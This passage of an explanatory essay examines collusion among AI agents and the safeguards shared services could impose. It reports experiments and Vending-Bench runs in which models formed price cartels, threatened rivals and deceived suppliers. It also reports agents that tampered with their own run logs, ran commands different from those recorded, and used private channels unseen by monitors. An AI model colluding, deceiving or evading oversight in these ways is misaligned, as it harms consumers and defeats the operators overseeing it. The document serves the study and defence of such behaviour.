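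Keeping to the agreement is worth 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + …, or 50/(1 − δ). If the other seller notices after k days, cheating is worth 100(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). The agreement therefore holds when 50 is at least 100(1 − δᵏ), which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ ½. With n sellers, each has a smaller share to lose, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The table gives the smallest δ at which the agreement holds.

| Sellers | Cheating goes unnoticed for 1 day | Cheating goes unnoticed for 4 days |
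|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

δ depends on more than patience. If there is a 10% chance each day that an agent's owner will replace it or leave the market, its δ is at most 0.9. Two sellers with a δ of 0.9 can sustain an agreement if cheating shows within six days (0.9⁶ = 0.53) but not if it takes seven (0.9⁷ = 0.48). A marketplace that switched from weekly price reports to live prices could therefore make collusion worthwhile without carrying a single message.

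A cartel member who cuts its price gains only because buyers notice the lower price before its rivals do. Cheating is therefore more tempting when buyers see prices quickly and less tempting when rivals do. A service that shows sellers each other's prices but hides them from buyers is the most useful to a cartel.

The condition describes when an agreement is stable, but not how agents reach one. Low prices are also stable, because a seller that expects its rival to charge only its cost gains nothing by charging more. Two agents that start with low prices need a way to raise them together, and only experiments can show whether language models find one.

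### Raising prices without messages

In 2024 Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language-model agents set prices for competing firms without telling them to collude. The agents charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly changed how much more. According to the summary in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, an agent tended to charge more after its rival had charged more, and changed its own price slowly. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation, as the model assumes.

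Fish and colleagues' sellers offered somewhat different products, which softens competition because some buyers stay with a favourite. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes a harder test with identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every buyer. Standard pricing programs, which learn by trial and error, usually end up charging the competitive price in this setting. Language-model agents set up like those of Fish and colleagues could keep prices above it. Whether they did depended on how the researchers deployed them and which competitors they faced. The researchers avoid calling this collusion because the word has a specific meaning in competition law.

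The experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) match the model in how prices depended on the weight agents gave to future profits. Agents told to value future profits kept prices high, agents told to care only about the present priced competitively, and prices rose steadily between the two. Prices did not change as steadily with the number of sellers. Two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price, three charged 36% more, four charged 11% more, and five charged only 3% more.

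In the table above, five sellers that notice cheating after one period need a δ of only 0.80. If the patient agents had a δ above that, the temptation to cheat can't explain why prices fell. The researchers found that larger groups took longer to settle on a common price and that four sellers held it less reliably than three. The agents probably struggled to find the price and stay on it without being able to discuss it, and a message channel would help most with that.

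*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports a stronger effect with five sellers. Five firms, all run by GPT-4, chose how much to produce, and the market price fell as total production rose. In three runs, average prices were 12% to 32% above the competitive benchmark, and every firm earned at least as much as it would have at that benchmark. The researchers argue that the agents could have reached the competitive outcome but deliberately held back. But agents that were only cautious about producing too much could behave the same way, and three runs with a 2023 model are weak evidence. Rivals also lose less in this game than in price competition, because a firm that produces slightly more takes only some of their sales, while a firm that slightly undercuts their price can take all of them.

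All these agents could see their rivals' moves from earlier rounds. The results don't show how prices would have changed if the agents had seen those moves later, so the claim that faster visibility helps collusion is still supported only by the model.

### When sellers have the same adviser

Suppose the marketplace's pricing tool calculates the best price as though there were only one seller, and recommends $20 to both firms. Both firms' agents follow the recommendation, and the price stays high without the threat of a price war. But an agent that tried $19 for a day would sell twice as many chargers, so the arrangement lasts only as long as neither agent tries a lower price.

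Collusion through a shared pricing tool is more durable if the tool learns from both firms' sales. Its records would then show that when one firm cuts its price, the other soon follows and both earn less, so the tool would advise against cutting. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that landlords who should have been competing shared private data through it and aligned their rents.

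Running on the same model could have a similar effect without any pricing tool. If two agents are certain to make the same choice, neither can undercut the other. They can only both charge $20 or both charge $19, and they earn more at $20. In the experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, agents with identical prompts did make the same choice, but this hurt them because they needed to spread their jobs across servers and instead all chose the same one.

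*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* supports the idea that similarity between agents matters for collusion. When the researchers set language-model agents against programs that learn by trial and error, the programs couldn't interpret the agents' cooperative price moves, and both sides drifted towards competitive prices. But language models from different companies are much more alike than these two kinds of software, and when they can also write to each other, they agree on prices quite easily.

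### Vending machines with an email account

The best-known examples come from Vending-Bench, a simulation run by Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models manage businesses. In the single-player version, a model gets $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make money. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, its score depends only on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, and customers almost always buy the cheapest option.

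In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in Andon Labs' Arena. Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, lists the agreed prices as $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. All three rivals agreed to them. Futurism reported that the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Andon Labs has since run the Arena with newer models.

| Reported in 2026 | Models | Price agreements |
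|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Opus 4.6 recruited the other three |
| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 proposed every one, Opus 4.8 accepted, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six runs |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None in four games |

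Some of the agents colluded deliberately. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes reasoning in which the model considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, noted that the rules didn't forbid coordinating prices, and went ahead. It then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also warned a rival that had cut its prices that a price war would hurt the rival first, which is an explicit version of the threat in the economists' model. In other runs it turned down collusion, apparently to avoid a penalty.

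Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered proposing it, calling it market stabilisation. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, and a larger share of them were about coordination. Despite its collusion, Fable 5 finished the Arena behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had never joined a cartel.

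The July runs show how weak these agreements can be. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink for less than $2.15, after paying $1.50 for it. Once the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight, and it matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus 5. Over the six runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3.

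Sol's move makes sense in the model. Suppose customers buy 90 drinks a day from the cheapest machine, and three machines split those sales equally when their prices are equal. At $2.15, each machine earns $19.50 a day. Sol earns $57.60 on the day it alone charges $2.14, and once both rivals match that price, each machine earns $19.20 a day. Sol gains $38.10 on the first day and then loses 30 cents a day, so its losses would take 127 days to cancel out the gain. The rivals noticed at once, but their response was far too mild to deter Sol. Fast detection supports an agreement only if the others are willing to respond with a real price war.

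In theory, a fixed end date makes cartels impossible. On the last day there is no future profit to lose, so every seller cheats. Since sellers know this, they have no reason to keep to the agreement the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. If the Arena agents knew when the game would end, as they probably did, they either didn't reason this far or didn't expect their rivals to.

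Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the three newest models did not collude, although all of them deceived suppliers. The improvement may be real, but four games is a small sample. If each game had a one-in-three chance of producing a cartel, there would still be about a 20% chance of seeing none in four games. Earlier models often recognised that they were in a simulation, and Andon Labs' researchers accept that the benchmark provides individual observations more than a firm comparison of models.

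Vending-Bench is also poor evidence about infrastructure. Every Arena agent could email its rivals, and Andon Labs hasn't published a version in which they couldn't, so the runs don't show how much email contributed to collusion. Measuring that requires an experiment that adds a channel and changes nothing else.

### Adding a private channel

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on agents that are supposed to cooperate. In one of their three settings, six agents divide up software tasks. Each knows its own skills and free time, and the group earns more when agents finish important tasks and avoid claiming the same one. The agents discuss their plans on a public channel for several rounds before each makes its choice.

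The researchers picked two agents at random and also gave them a private channel, without any hint that they should collude. They did this with 19 models. In another condition, they told the pair to maximise its combined reward. They calculated each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently if the other agents' choices had stayed the same. The pair has an advantage if its average regret is lower than the other agents'. A judge model also rated the pair's messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

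| Compared with no private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models in the first row are much weaker evidence than they seem. If the channel had no effect, each pair would be about as likely to gain an advantage as to lose one, and 11 or more of 19 would gain one about a third of the time. Nakamura and colleagues found that the private channel raised the average collusion rating by 0.51 points, with a margin of error that clearly excludes zero. The average advantage also rose, but well within the range of chance. They say the channel mainly affected communication, and they use "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan to collude but then choose as they otherwise would.

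Even the effect on communication may be partly innocent. In a sample message from a pair without the instruction, one agent claims a high-priority task that suits its skills and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, as a good colleague would. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from the effect of secrecy.

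They did find an effect on actions for one model, GPT-4.1 mini, when they extended its test from 10 random set-ups to 50. But they had chosen this model because its pairs had gained a large advantage in the first test, so the result probably overstates the channel's effect on a typical model. Larger models tended to gain less advantage from the channel than smaller ones.

Control over a shared resource mattered more. In a simulated hospital system, one agent, the provisioner, distributes supplies among hospitals, and other agents each run a department. The researchers told some groups of agents to favour themselves covertly without lowering the overall result. Groups that included the provisioner had a regret of 0.02 to 0.08, where 0 is the best they could do. Groups of only department agents had a regret of 0.20 to 0.32, because they had few ways to influence anything outside their own departments.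 An agent that runs a shared service can therefore be a much more useful partner in collusion than several agents that only use it.

Persuading other agents helped colluders less than Nakamura and colleagues suggest. They gave colluding agents three tactics: presenting bad choices as helpful, claiming authority, and offering favours. In their published averages for the task-sharing setting, persuasion helped the colluders in only 13 of 27 combinations of model, network and tactic, about what chance would produce, although they write that it generally helped. Agents that claimed authority or traded favours sometimes ended up competing with their own partners for the same task.

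A channel that everyone shares can also protect the agents outside a group of colluders. Nakamura and colleagues had dishonest agents spread false claims in a meeting-scheduling task, for instance that a colleague was away all week. When each dishonest agent lied about a different colleague, honest agents often rejected the claims in networks where any agent could reach any other within two steps, because they could check with their neighbours. This protection weakened when several dishonest agents told the same lie about one colleague, and belief in the lie grew roughly in line with the number of agents telling it.

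*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) extends this kind of test to crime. Its benchmark, MultiAgentFraudBench, simulates a social platform where groups of agents try to commit financial fraud. The researchers examined whether the agents could work together and what made them succeed. They also tried using other agents as monitors to block suspects, and encouraging honest agents to report fraud and share information on the same platform the fraudsters used to plan it. Because the simulation starts with malicious agents, it tests how well agents commit fraud together, not whether ordinary agents would turn to it.

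### The private agent network argument

In all these experiments, someone put the agents together, but the independent writer who traced the Automaton wallet published an argument in 2026 about agents that nobody has assembled. The writer uses the term "private agent network" for a loose population of agents that communicate through channels no single monitor can see, keep information between sessions, copy useful behaviour from each other and act in the world through tools, payments and hired people. The writer argues that every component of such a network already exists, but doesn't claim that the network itself does. Agents with different owners can meet on Moltbook, pay from Automaton's wallets and hire people through RentAHuman. They can also exchange private messages through AgentDM, which is designed so that its operator doesn't monitor what agents write.

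These components can reinforce each other. An agent that keeps records can learn from what worked before, share the lesson over a private channel, and use a wallet to pay for the next attempt. No single agent would need a long-term plan, because strategies that work would last longer and spread further. Agents could also hide signals in ordinary-looking messages, a risk Reid and colleagues mention in general terms. But they have little reason to do this on a service nobody monitors, so the argument doesn't depend on it.

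The writer expects agents to improve soonest at tasks whose results can be checked automatically. A payment clears or it doesn't, and a stolen password works or fails, so agents can discard failed attempts without anyone judging them. Agents can't check this way whether a five-year plan is wise. Those built on a few similar models may also share a mistaken view of the plan, in which case agreement among a thousand of them would add little evidence. On this account, the near-term danger is a gradual accumulation of skills such as breaking into systems, rather than a network with a grand strategy.

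The argument's main weakness, which the writer concedes, is that components existing side by side are not an integrated network. Different people built them without coordinating, and there is no evidence that anyone has connected them or could easily do so. Evidence from the components also weakens the argument. Agents on Moltbook rarely answered each other and kept no memory of earlier partners, and the Automaton agent spent thousands of times what it earned.

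Agents with different owners also have less reason to cooperate than the July agents, which had the same developer, worked on the same problem and mostly used the same model. An owner pays for every message and every hour of computation, and would probably stop an agent that used them on strangers' projects. Even in Vending-Bench, where cooperation could be profitable, agents with competing goals repeatedly broke their promises.

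In the price model, an agreement holds only if members can recognise and punish a cheater. In a network without identity binding, a cheater can return under a new name, so it may never face the price war meant to deter it. Private channels make this worse because they hide an agent's past conduct from other members as well as from monitors.

This objection is weaker for simple trades than for long joint projects. An agent buying a stolen password can test it before paying, or lose a small sum and try another seller, so neither side has to trust the other for long. Such trades are also the self-checking tasks that worry the writer most. Conflicting principals and missing identities therefore make a lasting conspiracy among strangers' agents unlikely, but a market where those agents trade stolen data or hacking tools is more plausible.

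The writer admits that the argument is easier to confirm than to refute, and is cautious about it for that reason. One verified private relay or documented case of agents reusing stolen credentials would strengthen it. To weaken it, someone would have to show that private channels go almost unused over a long period. Most experiments with groups of agents last hours, which is too short to show this because the network would develop over months.

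No one has seen such a network, which is some evidence that none exists. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that one exists, and a 30% chance that someone would discover it within a year if it did. A year without a discovery should lower the reader's estimate to about 7%. If the chance of discovery were 90%, the estimate would fall to about 1%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how closely people are looking, and the writer proposes a project to observe agents' coordination over months. Researchers could study Moltbook only because its posts were public, and a service that does not read its messages gives them much less to work with.

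## What safeguards can a shared service carry?

An operator that never reads its users' messages can still decide who may use the service, how much they may use, what it records and when it stops. Chan and colleagues catalogue measures of this kind, and Reid and colleagues sort them by who can apply them. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) design a market where agents deal with each other only under rules that the operator enforces in software. They acknowledge that many of their measures don't exist yet, so much of the evidence comes from older versions of these measures that services use with people.

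### Knowing who is behind an agent

In identity binding, the operator verifies a person or company, for example through a bank account or an official document, and then ties that identity to the agent's login or actions. An agent ID marks one running copy of an agent, so an operator can suspend that copy while the owner's other agents keep working, or trace a sub-agent back to the agent that started it.

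Binding works against people who hide behind many accounts. If Moltbook had allowed each agent ten posts a day, a person with 88 agents, the average, could have published 880, while a limit of ten per person would have kept them to ten. In July, binding would have achieved little, because every agent in the package store belonged to OpenAI. Agent IDs would have been more useful there, especially in the spring, when all the agents used the same login and the store couldn't tell them apart.

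Both measures fail if someone steals or lends the credential. The software company Gravitee surveyed more than 1,600 technical leaders and found that 46% still authenticate agents with shared API keys, according to Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026). Such a key proves only that the caller has it. Owners can also clone an agent, split it into versions or merge it with another, so Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want IDs to record an agent's ancestry. Reid and colleagues point out that, without a central provider, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it has been withdrawn. The usual remedy is a credential that expires quickly, but this works poorly for agents that run for months.

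One safeguard already running is the Agent Name Service, which uses the domain name system, the internet's directory of website names, to show which website owner an agent belongs to. GoDaddy, which sells website names, says the service has been in production since November 2025. The service joined the Linux Foundation a year later with eleven supporting organisations, according to GoDaddy's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). But website names are cheap to buy, so a name alone is weak evidence of who is behind it.

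Permission is harder to verify than identity. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports a World Bank specialist's assessment of government systems. She rated them strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partly able to establish whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. She described the ability to confirm that a particular action is within the agent's authority as still "to be built".

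### What a certificate can promise

A certificate is a signed claim about an agent, for instance that it can't make payments or that a person reviews its actions. An operator could admit only agents with certain certificates. Someone competent has to check the claim, and the operator needs to know that the certificate is still valid and belongs to the copy of the agent it is dealing with. It is fairly easy to check which tools an agent can use but harder to check how it will behave, and Chan and colleagues warn that claims about behavior could create a false sense of security.

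TRUSTe is a poor precedent for certificates. The company certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. Chan and colleagues cite a study that found sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Untrustworthy businesses have the most to gain from a seal, so lax checks attract them.

Testing agents one at a time also misses harm that appears only in groups. An agent from the July test might have passed any test it took alone, with no board to join. Reid and colleagues therefore propose shared test environments, where agents from several organisations interact before their owners deploy them. Common standards are at an early stage. The US standards agency NIST received about 650 responses to a paper on agent identity in February 2026 and is still working out baseline requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will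 form the basis of AI agents* (2026).

### Separate entrances and fewer permissions

An agent channel is an interface to a service that only agents use. If malicious text starts spreading from agent to agent, the operator can shut that channel while people keep using the service through their own interface. Payment companies already do something similar. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase on the cardholder's behalf.

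The difficulty is getting agents to use the channel. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting them with higher rate limits and simpler pages, and they think this is urgent because agents that learn to use ordinary websites will have less reason to switch. Forcing agents to use the channel is hard because CAPTCHAs are unreliable and an agent that works suspiciously fast can slow down to avoid detection. DataDome, which sells bot protection, found that visitors falsely claiming to be a known agent got through on about 80% of the sites it tested.

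Inside a company, it may be more useful to separate agents from each other. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a market into sections, with a monitored gateway between them, and giving each agent only the permissions its registered role requires. OpenAI's agents needed to install packages but not to create folders. The store's software granted the two permissions together, so OpenAI would have had to change the software or put a filter in front of it. Either change would have prevented posting on the main board, without anyone having to recognise a message.

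### Quotas and prices

Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint can't protect a shared resource, because an owner who restrains an agent loses out to owners who don't. They cite research showing that commons managed by people can last with monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions (penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences). Someone has to impose those conditions on agents, and the shared service is the natural place to do it.

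A quota can also shape how agents use a channel nobody planned. The July agents wrote about 70,000 messages that weren't files, or about 60 each on average, but they created about 1.2 million entries, or 1,000 each, mostly pieces of files. A cap of 100 entries per agent would have blocked most of the file-sharing and restrained the busiest organisers. It would not have prevented the board, and the average agent could still have written all its messages.

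Prices can discourage agents from cluttering a shared service. Tomašev and colleagues describe a database that many agents search, where each redundant entry makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. Their operator would charge for each new entry according to its similarity to existing ones, so that a 95% redundant entry would cost a lot and a new, verifiable one very little. They concede that redundancy is sometimes useful. In the example of the ten agents and the faulty machine, only a repeated test could have revealed the misread result, and a fee on duplicates would have discouraged that test.

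### Records that agents can't rewrite

Some July agents tampered with the records of their own runs, so an operator needs a record that the agents it describes can't change. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 51, so anyone who checks can detect the change.

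An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint. The operator can guard against this by regularly publishing the latest one somewhere the intruder can't reach. GoDaddy and a partner have drafted a standard for doing this in the Agent Name Service. The public sees only a fingerprint of the register, but can use it to check that nobody has quietly removed an agent's registration or changed its history.

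Logs of this kind prove that nobody changed an entry after writing it, but not that the entry was true. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign the record of its own agents' actions, but they note that a signature shows only that the organisation vouches for the record. In July, some agents ran one command while their record showed another, so the record has to come from the system that carries out the command, outside the agent's reach.

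A board's log should cover edits and reads as well as posts. Reid and colleagues cite a finding that Moltbook let anyone edit any post without logging in, so someone could make a post malicious after it had been checked. They also describe taint tracing, in which software tags each piece of text with its origin and keeps the tag as agents pass the text on. An operator who finds a malicious instruction can then look up which agents received it.

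### Reputation and deposits

A reputation system lets an agent look up how a stranger's past dealings with others went. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest building one from signed credentials. After a successful sale, a marketplace gives the seller's agent a signed statement that the sale succeeded. The agent shows it to the next buyer, who can verify the signature and decide whether to trust the marketplace that issued it. Unlike a rating on one website, the statement can be used on other services.

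An agent's owner can inflate its reputation by opening more accounts that praise it. Researchers call the use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. The defence is to discard praise from accounts with the same owner, which requires linking accounts to their owners, known as identity binding. Reid and colleagues report that language models also give praise too much weight when they summarise what others have said, and in August 2026 the researchers knew of no working system that resisted both problems. ERC-8004, a protocol on the Ethereum blockchain, offers shared registers of agents' identities, customer feedback and independent checks, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. But registration alone doesn't stop one person from registering many agents.

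A bad reputation also does little to deter an agent that can start again under a new name. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents pay a deposit before taking on high-stakes work, and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. If cheating gains an agent $100 and the overseer catches one cheat in five, the deposit has to exceed $500 to make cheating unprofitable. If the overseer also wrongly condemns 1% of honest jobs, each honest job costs an average of $5 in lost deposits, which is half the price of a $10 errand. Deposits therefore suit large transactions much better than the small tasks typical of RentAHuman.

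### Looking at outcomes

Reading messages can reveal agents that openly agree on a price, but not tacit collusion, because the agents send no messages about it. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in places with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing software. The programs couldn't communicate. They weren't language models, but the outcome would look the same if they had been.

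An operator can look for coordination in agents' actions. It can record each action with its time and owner, estimate how often such actions would coincide if the agents were acting independently, and investigate when they coincide more often than that.

- With prices, the sign is sellers that raise them together, or margins that stay high when costs fall.
- With other actions, it may be several accounts that bid, post or switch supplier within seconds of each other, or money that passes round a circle of accounts and returns to where it started.
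- With load, it is a sudden change in how agents use the service. A package store where agents normally only install things should see few new folders, and the July agents created thousands within hours.

Each sign can have an innocent cause. A supplier may have raised its price to all the sellers. The agents may also run on the same model and respond similarly to the same news, as when Ezaki and colleagues' agents all crowded onto one server to their own disadvantage. An operator can test for the second cause by showing the news to some agents later than others. If the delayed agents act later, they were responding to the news.

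Monitoring for rare events also produces many false alarms. Suppose a marketplace lists 10,000 products, each sold by three agents, and each agent independently raises its price on one day in ten. All three will raise the price of a given product on the same day by chance once in a thousand days (0.1³), which makes ten coincidences a day across the marketplace. If the agents selling ten of the products collude on a price rise once a week, they add 1.4 cases a day, so only about one alarm in eight is real. If each takes an hour to investigate, the alarms would occupy more than one full-time person.

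The operator could wait until the same three agents have raised their prices together three times in 30 days. Chance alone would then produce about three false alarms in two years across the marketplace. But colluders would charge high prices for about two weeks before their third joint rise, and the calculation assumes the agents raise prices for unrelated reasons. If one supplier's repeated price increases affect 500 products, all 500 could still set off the alarm. So the operator also needs cost data, which sellers may not want to provide.

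Operators can also make tacit collusion harder instead of trying to detect it. In the price model, an agreement is harder to sustain when sellers are slow to notice each other's price cuts. Showing sellers their rivals' prices a few days late would therefore help, but buyers need current prices, and a seller's agent can pose as a buyer to see them.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker slows or stops activity when a measurement passes a threshold. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to pause trading in a crash. Reid and colleagues recall the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading contributed to a fall that temporarily cut the value of US shares by about $1 trillion. A pause gives people time to find out what is happening before programs reacting to each other make it worse.

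Tomašev and colleagues propose several levels of response. If transactions between agents suddenly accelerate, or one group takes an unusual share of the computing power, the operator first raises fees or tightens rate limits for those agents. If that fails, it pauses all non-essential activity, and people classify the anomaly before the market reopens. *Virtual Agent Economies* adds a step in between, in which software places a temporary hold on an account or transaction while it collects evidence, and people review only the difficult cases.

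Small circuit breakers already exist, such as Claude Code's rule that brings in the user after three blocked actions in a row. A breaker would also have been useful against Moltbook's spam campaigns. On 9 February, during the token craze, the site averaged about 260 posts a minute, and the busiest minute of spam that 10a Labs describes had about 5,000. A threshold of ten times the average would have caught the burst within a minute. But if the breaker stopped all posting, anyone with enough accounts could trigger it to silence the board. Pausing only new or suspicious accounts would avoid this.

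Agents can also learn a fixed threshold and stay just below it. Tomašev's and Reid's groups therefore both want operators to keep the triggers secret, and Tomašev's group also wants operators to vary them. But if the triggers are secret, honest developers can't tell in advance what will get their agents stopped. A sudden halt can also do damage, such as by leaving a file half-written or a lock in place, so the system needs a safe way to resume.

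No operator can stop a failure that has spread to other services. Reid and colleagues found no arrangement for halting several platforms together, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that triggered such a halt and interrupted other people's business.

### Reports and reversals

Users and agents can report what an operator's measurements miss. Chan and colleagues think agents could be especially useful for reporting on agents that run on their owners' computers, where no company monitors them. The service needs a form that agents can fill in, a way to sort the reports, and people able to act on them. Agents can also write convincing false reports, and an attacker could flood the system to hide a real incident. Making reporters traceable would reduce this, but some people would then stay silent. Aviation deals with a similar reluctance by keeping reports confidential.

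After confirming harm, an operator may be able to undo it. Banks already cancel fraudulent payments. Chan and colleagues also mention experimental software that can return a system to its state before an agent acted. Reid and colleagues recommend clearance periods, which delay the point when a deal becomes final so that a person has time to cancel it. Some disputes are about what the parties agreed to. The American Arbitration Association has launched a protocol that lets agents find and record the legal terms of a deal and the way to contest it, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*.

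Fast removal matters most on a board. Suppose 10,000 agents check at evenly spread times and the operator deletes a malicious post after ten minutes. If agents check every four hours, about 420 will already have loaded it. If they check every 30 minutes, as on Moltbook from February, about 3,300 will have. Deleting the post doesn't remove it from those agents' notes or undo any command they ran.

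Reversal makes it harder for merchants to plan if buyers' agents can cancel at will, and it may lead owners to supervise their agents less if someone else will repair the damage. Chan and colleagues suggest treating reversal as insurance, with premiums and a share of each loss left to the owner.

### Three cases compared

The value of each measure depends heavily on the service. The last column gives its state of use as of late 2026.

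| Measure | Public board | Accidental channel in a company | Hiring marketplace | State of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Limits people with many accounts | Adds little, since one company owns the agents | Shows who answers for a job | Common for people, early for agents |
| Agent IDs | Allow the operator to suspend one agent | Show which agent wrote an entry | Connect one agent's tasks | First services running |
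| Certificates | Could keep out agents with risky permissions | Miss group behaviour | Could confirm a spending limit | Mostly proposed |
| Separate channels, fewer permissions | Stop attacks on agents without shutting out people | Can remove the ability to write | Show the route of a task, not its author | In use |
| Quotas and prices | Curb floods if set per person | Block bulk file-sharing | Discourage mass postings | Quotas in use, clutter fees proposed |
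| Protected records | Reveal edited posts | Reveal tampering | Help settle disputes over pay | Partly in use |
| Reputation and deposits | Easy to inflate | Little use among one company's agents | Warn workers about non-payers | Ratings in use, deposits for agents proposed |
| Outcome monitoring | Finds bursts and duplicate text | Finds unexpected writing | Finds linked tasks | Applied to petrol prices, proposed for groups of agents |
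| Circuit breakers | Stop floods, but attackers may trigger them | Could halt a new board early | Hold suspicious payments | In use on stock exchanges and in some coding agents |
| Reports and reversal | Remove posts, not their effects | Restore files, not leaked secrets | Refund money, not finished work | In use for card payments |

For an accidental channel, the easiest measure, removing agents' write access, is probably also the best, because it stops them from posting. A public board exists for people to write on, so it has to rely on limits per person and quick removal instead. On a hiring marketplace, the most valuable measure is identity binding, because workers and investigators both need to find the person behind the task.

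*Virtual Agent Economies* recommends trying such measures in small, supervised pilots, for example with agents that manage a university campus's electricity. No published trial compares these safeguards on the same group of agents, so the table's judgements are based on the three cases and on how each measure works.

### Privacy

Identity binding reduces anonymity even for people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues mention the risks to whistleblowers and to people whose safety depends on hiding their identity. Hadfield and colleagues propose a compromise in which a registry verifies the owner and gives the agent a pseudonym (a pairwise pseudonymous identifier) that other parties can check without learning the owner's name. In everyday dealings they might confirm only that the pseudonym is valid, but for a large money transfer they could ask to see the agent's authorisation. A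 neutral third party would hold the most sensitive information and release it only through a legal process after the agent had caused harm.

"Pairwise" normally means that each service sees a different pseudonym, which prevents services from pooling what they know about a user. Separate pseudonyms also hide some kinds of misuse. In the example of the three workers hired to identify union organisers, an agent could post each task on a different marketplace under a different pseudonym. Nobody could connect the tasks without asking the registry, and nobody would ask because each task looks harmless. The registry could reveal that two pseudonyms have the same owner without naming the owner, but someone would first have to suspect a connection.

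*Virtual Agent Economies* has a similar conflict between its recommendations for a permanent record of everything agents do and for zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could prove that it can pay $50 without disclosing its budget, so the seller couldn't raise the price to match the budget. The agent can also generate a new proof for each transaction, so that observers can't link its transactions. This protects the agent's user from being tracked, but it hides the patterns that outcome monitoring needs. Sealing the record until a court opens it helps investigators after harm has occurred but does little for an operator trying to prevent it.

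### Small developers and lost coordination

Safeguards with a fixed cost burden small developers most. If an audit costs $10,000, a company with 100,000 customers pays ten cents per customer, while one with ten customers pays $1,000 per customer. Deposits have the same effect, since a $500 deposit per agent would tie up $50,000 for a developer running 100 agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest reducing disclosure duties for small firms. But they also worry that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so careless agents could drive out careful ones unless buyers pay more for certified agents. Hadfield and colleagues would scale the checks to the risk, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They warn that very strict payment rules could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where there is less oversight.

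Some safeguards also prevent useful coordination. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange structured forms instead of free text, which makes it harder to plan collusion or pass on malicious instructions. But agents can't use a form to say anything its designer didn't foresee. The July agents posted a warning within ten minutes not to repeat a dangerous experiment, and a form for package requests would have had no field for it. An operator could instead allow free text but hold each post for ten minutes while software checks it. The delay would hardly matter to agents that wake every few hours, but in July another agent could have repeated the experiment before the warning appeared.

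## Who should run shared services for agents, and who answers for them?

An operator that delays every post by ten minutes, or asks for a bank account at registration, will lose some users to a service that doesn't. Whether it takes these steps anyway depends on who owns it, what its users demand, and who is liable when something goes wrong.

### What companies will build unprompted

Companies have good reasons to build most of what agents need. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects them to offer spending limits, previews of an agent's actions and ways to undo them, because people prefer agents they can control. He also expects them to build tools for agents' dealings with websites and with each other. The owners of a review site, for example, want to block agents that post fake reviews but admit agents that help people buy things.

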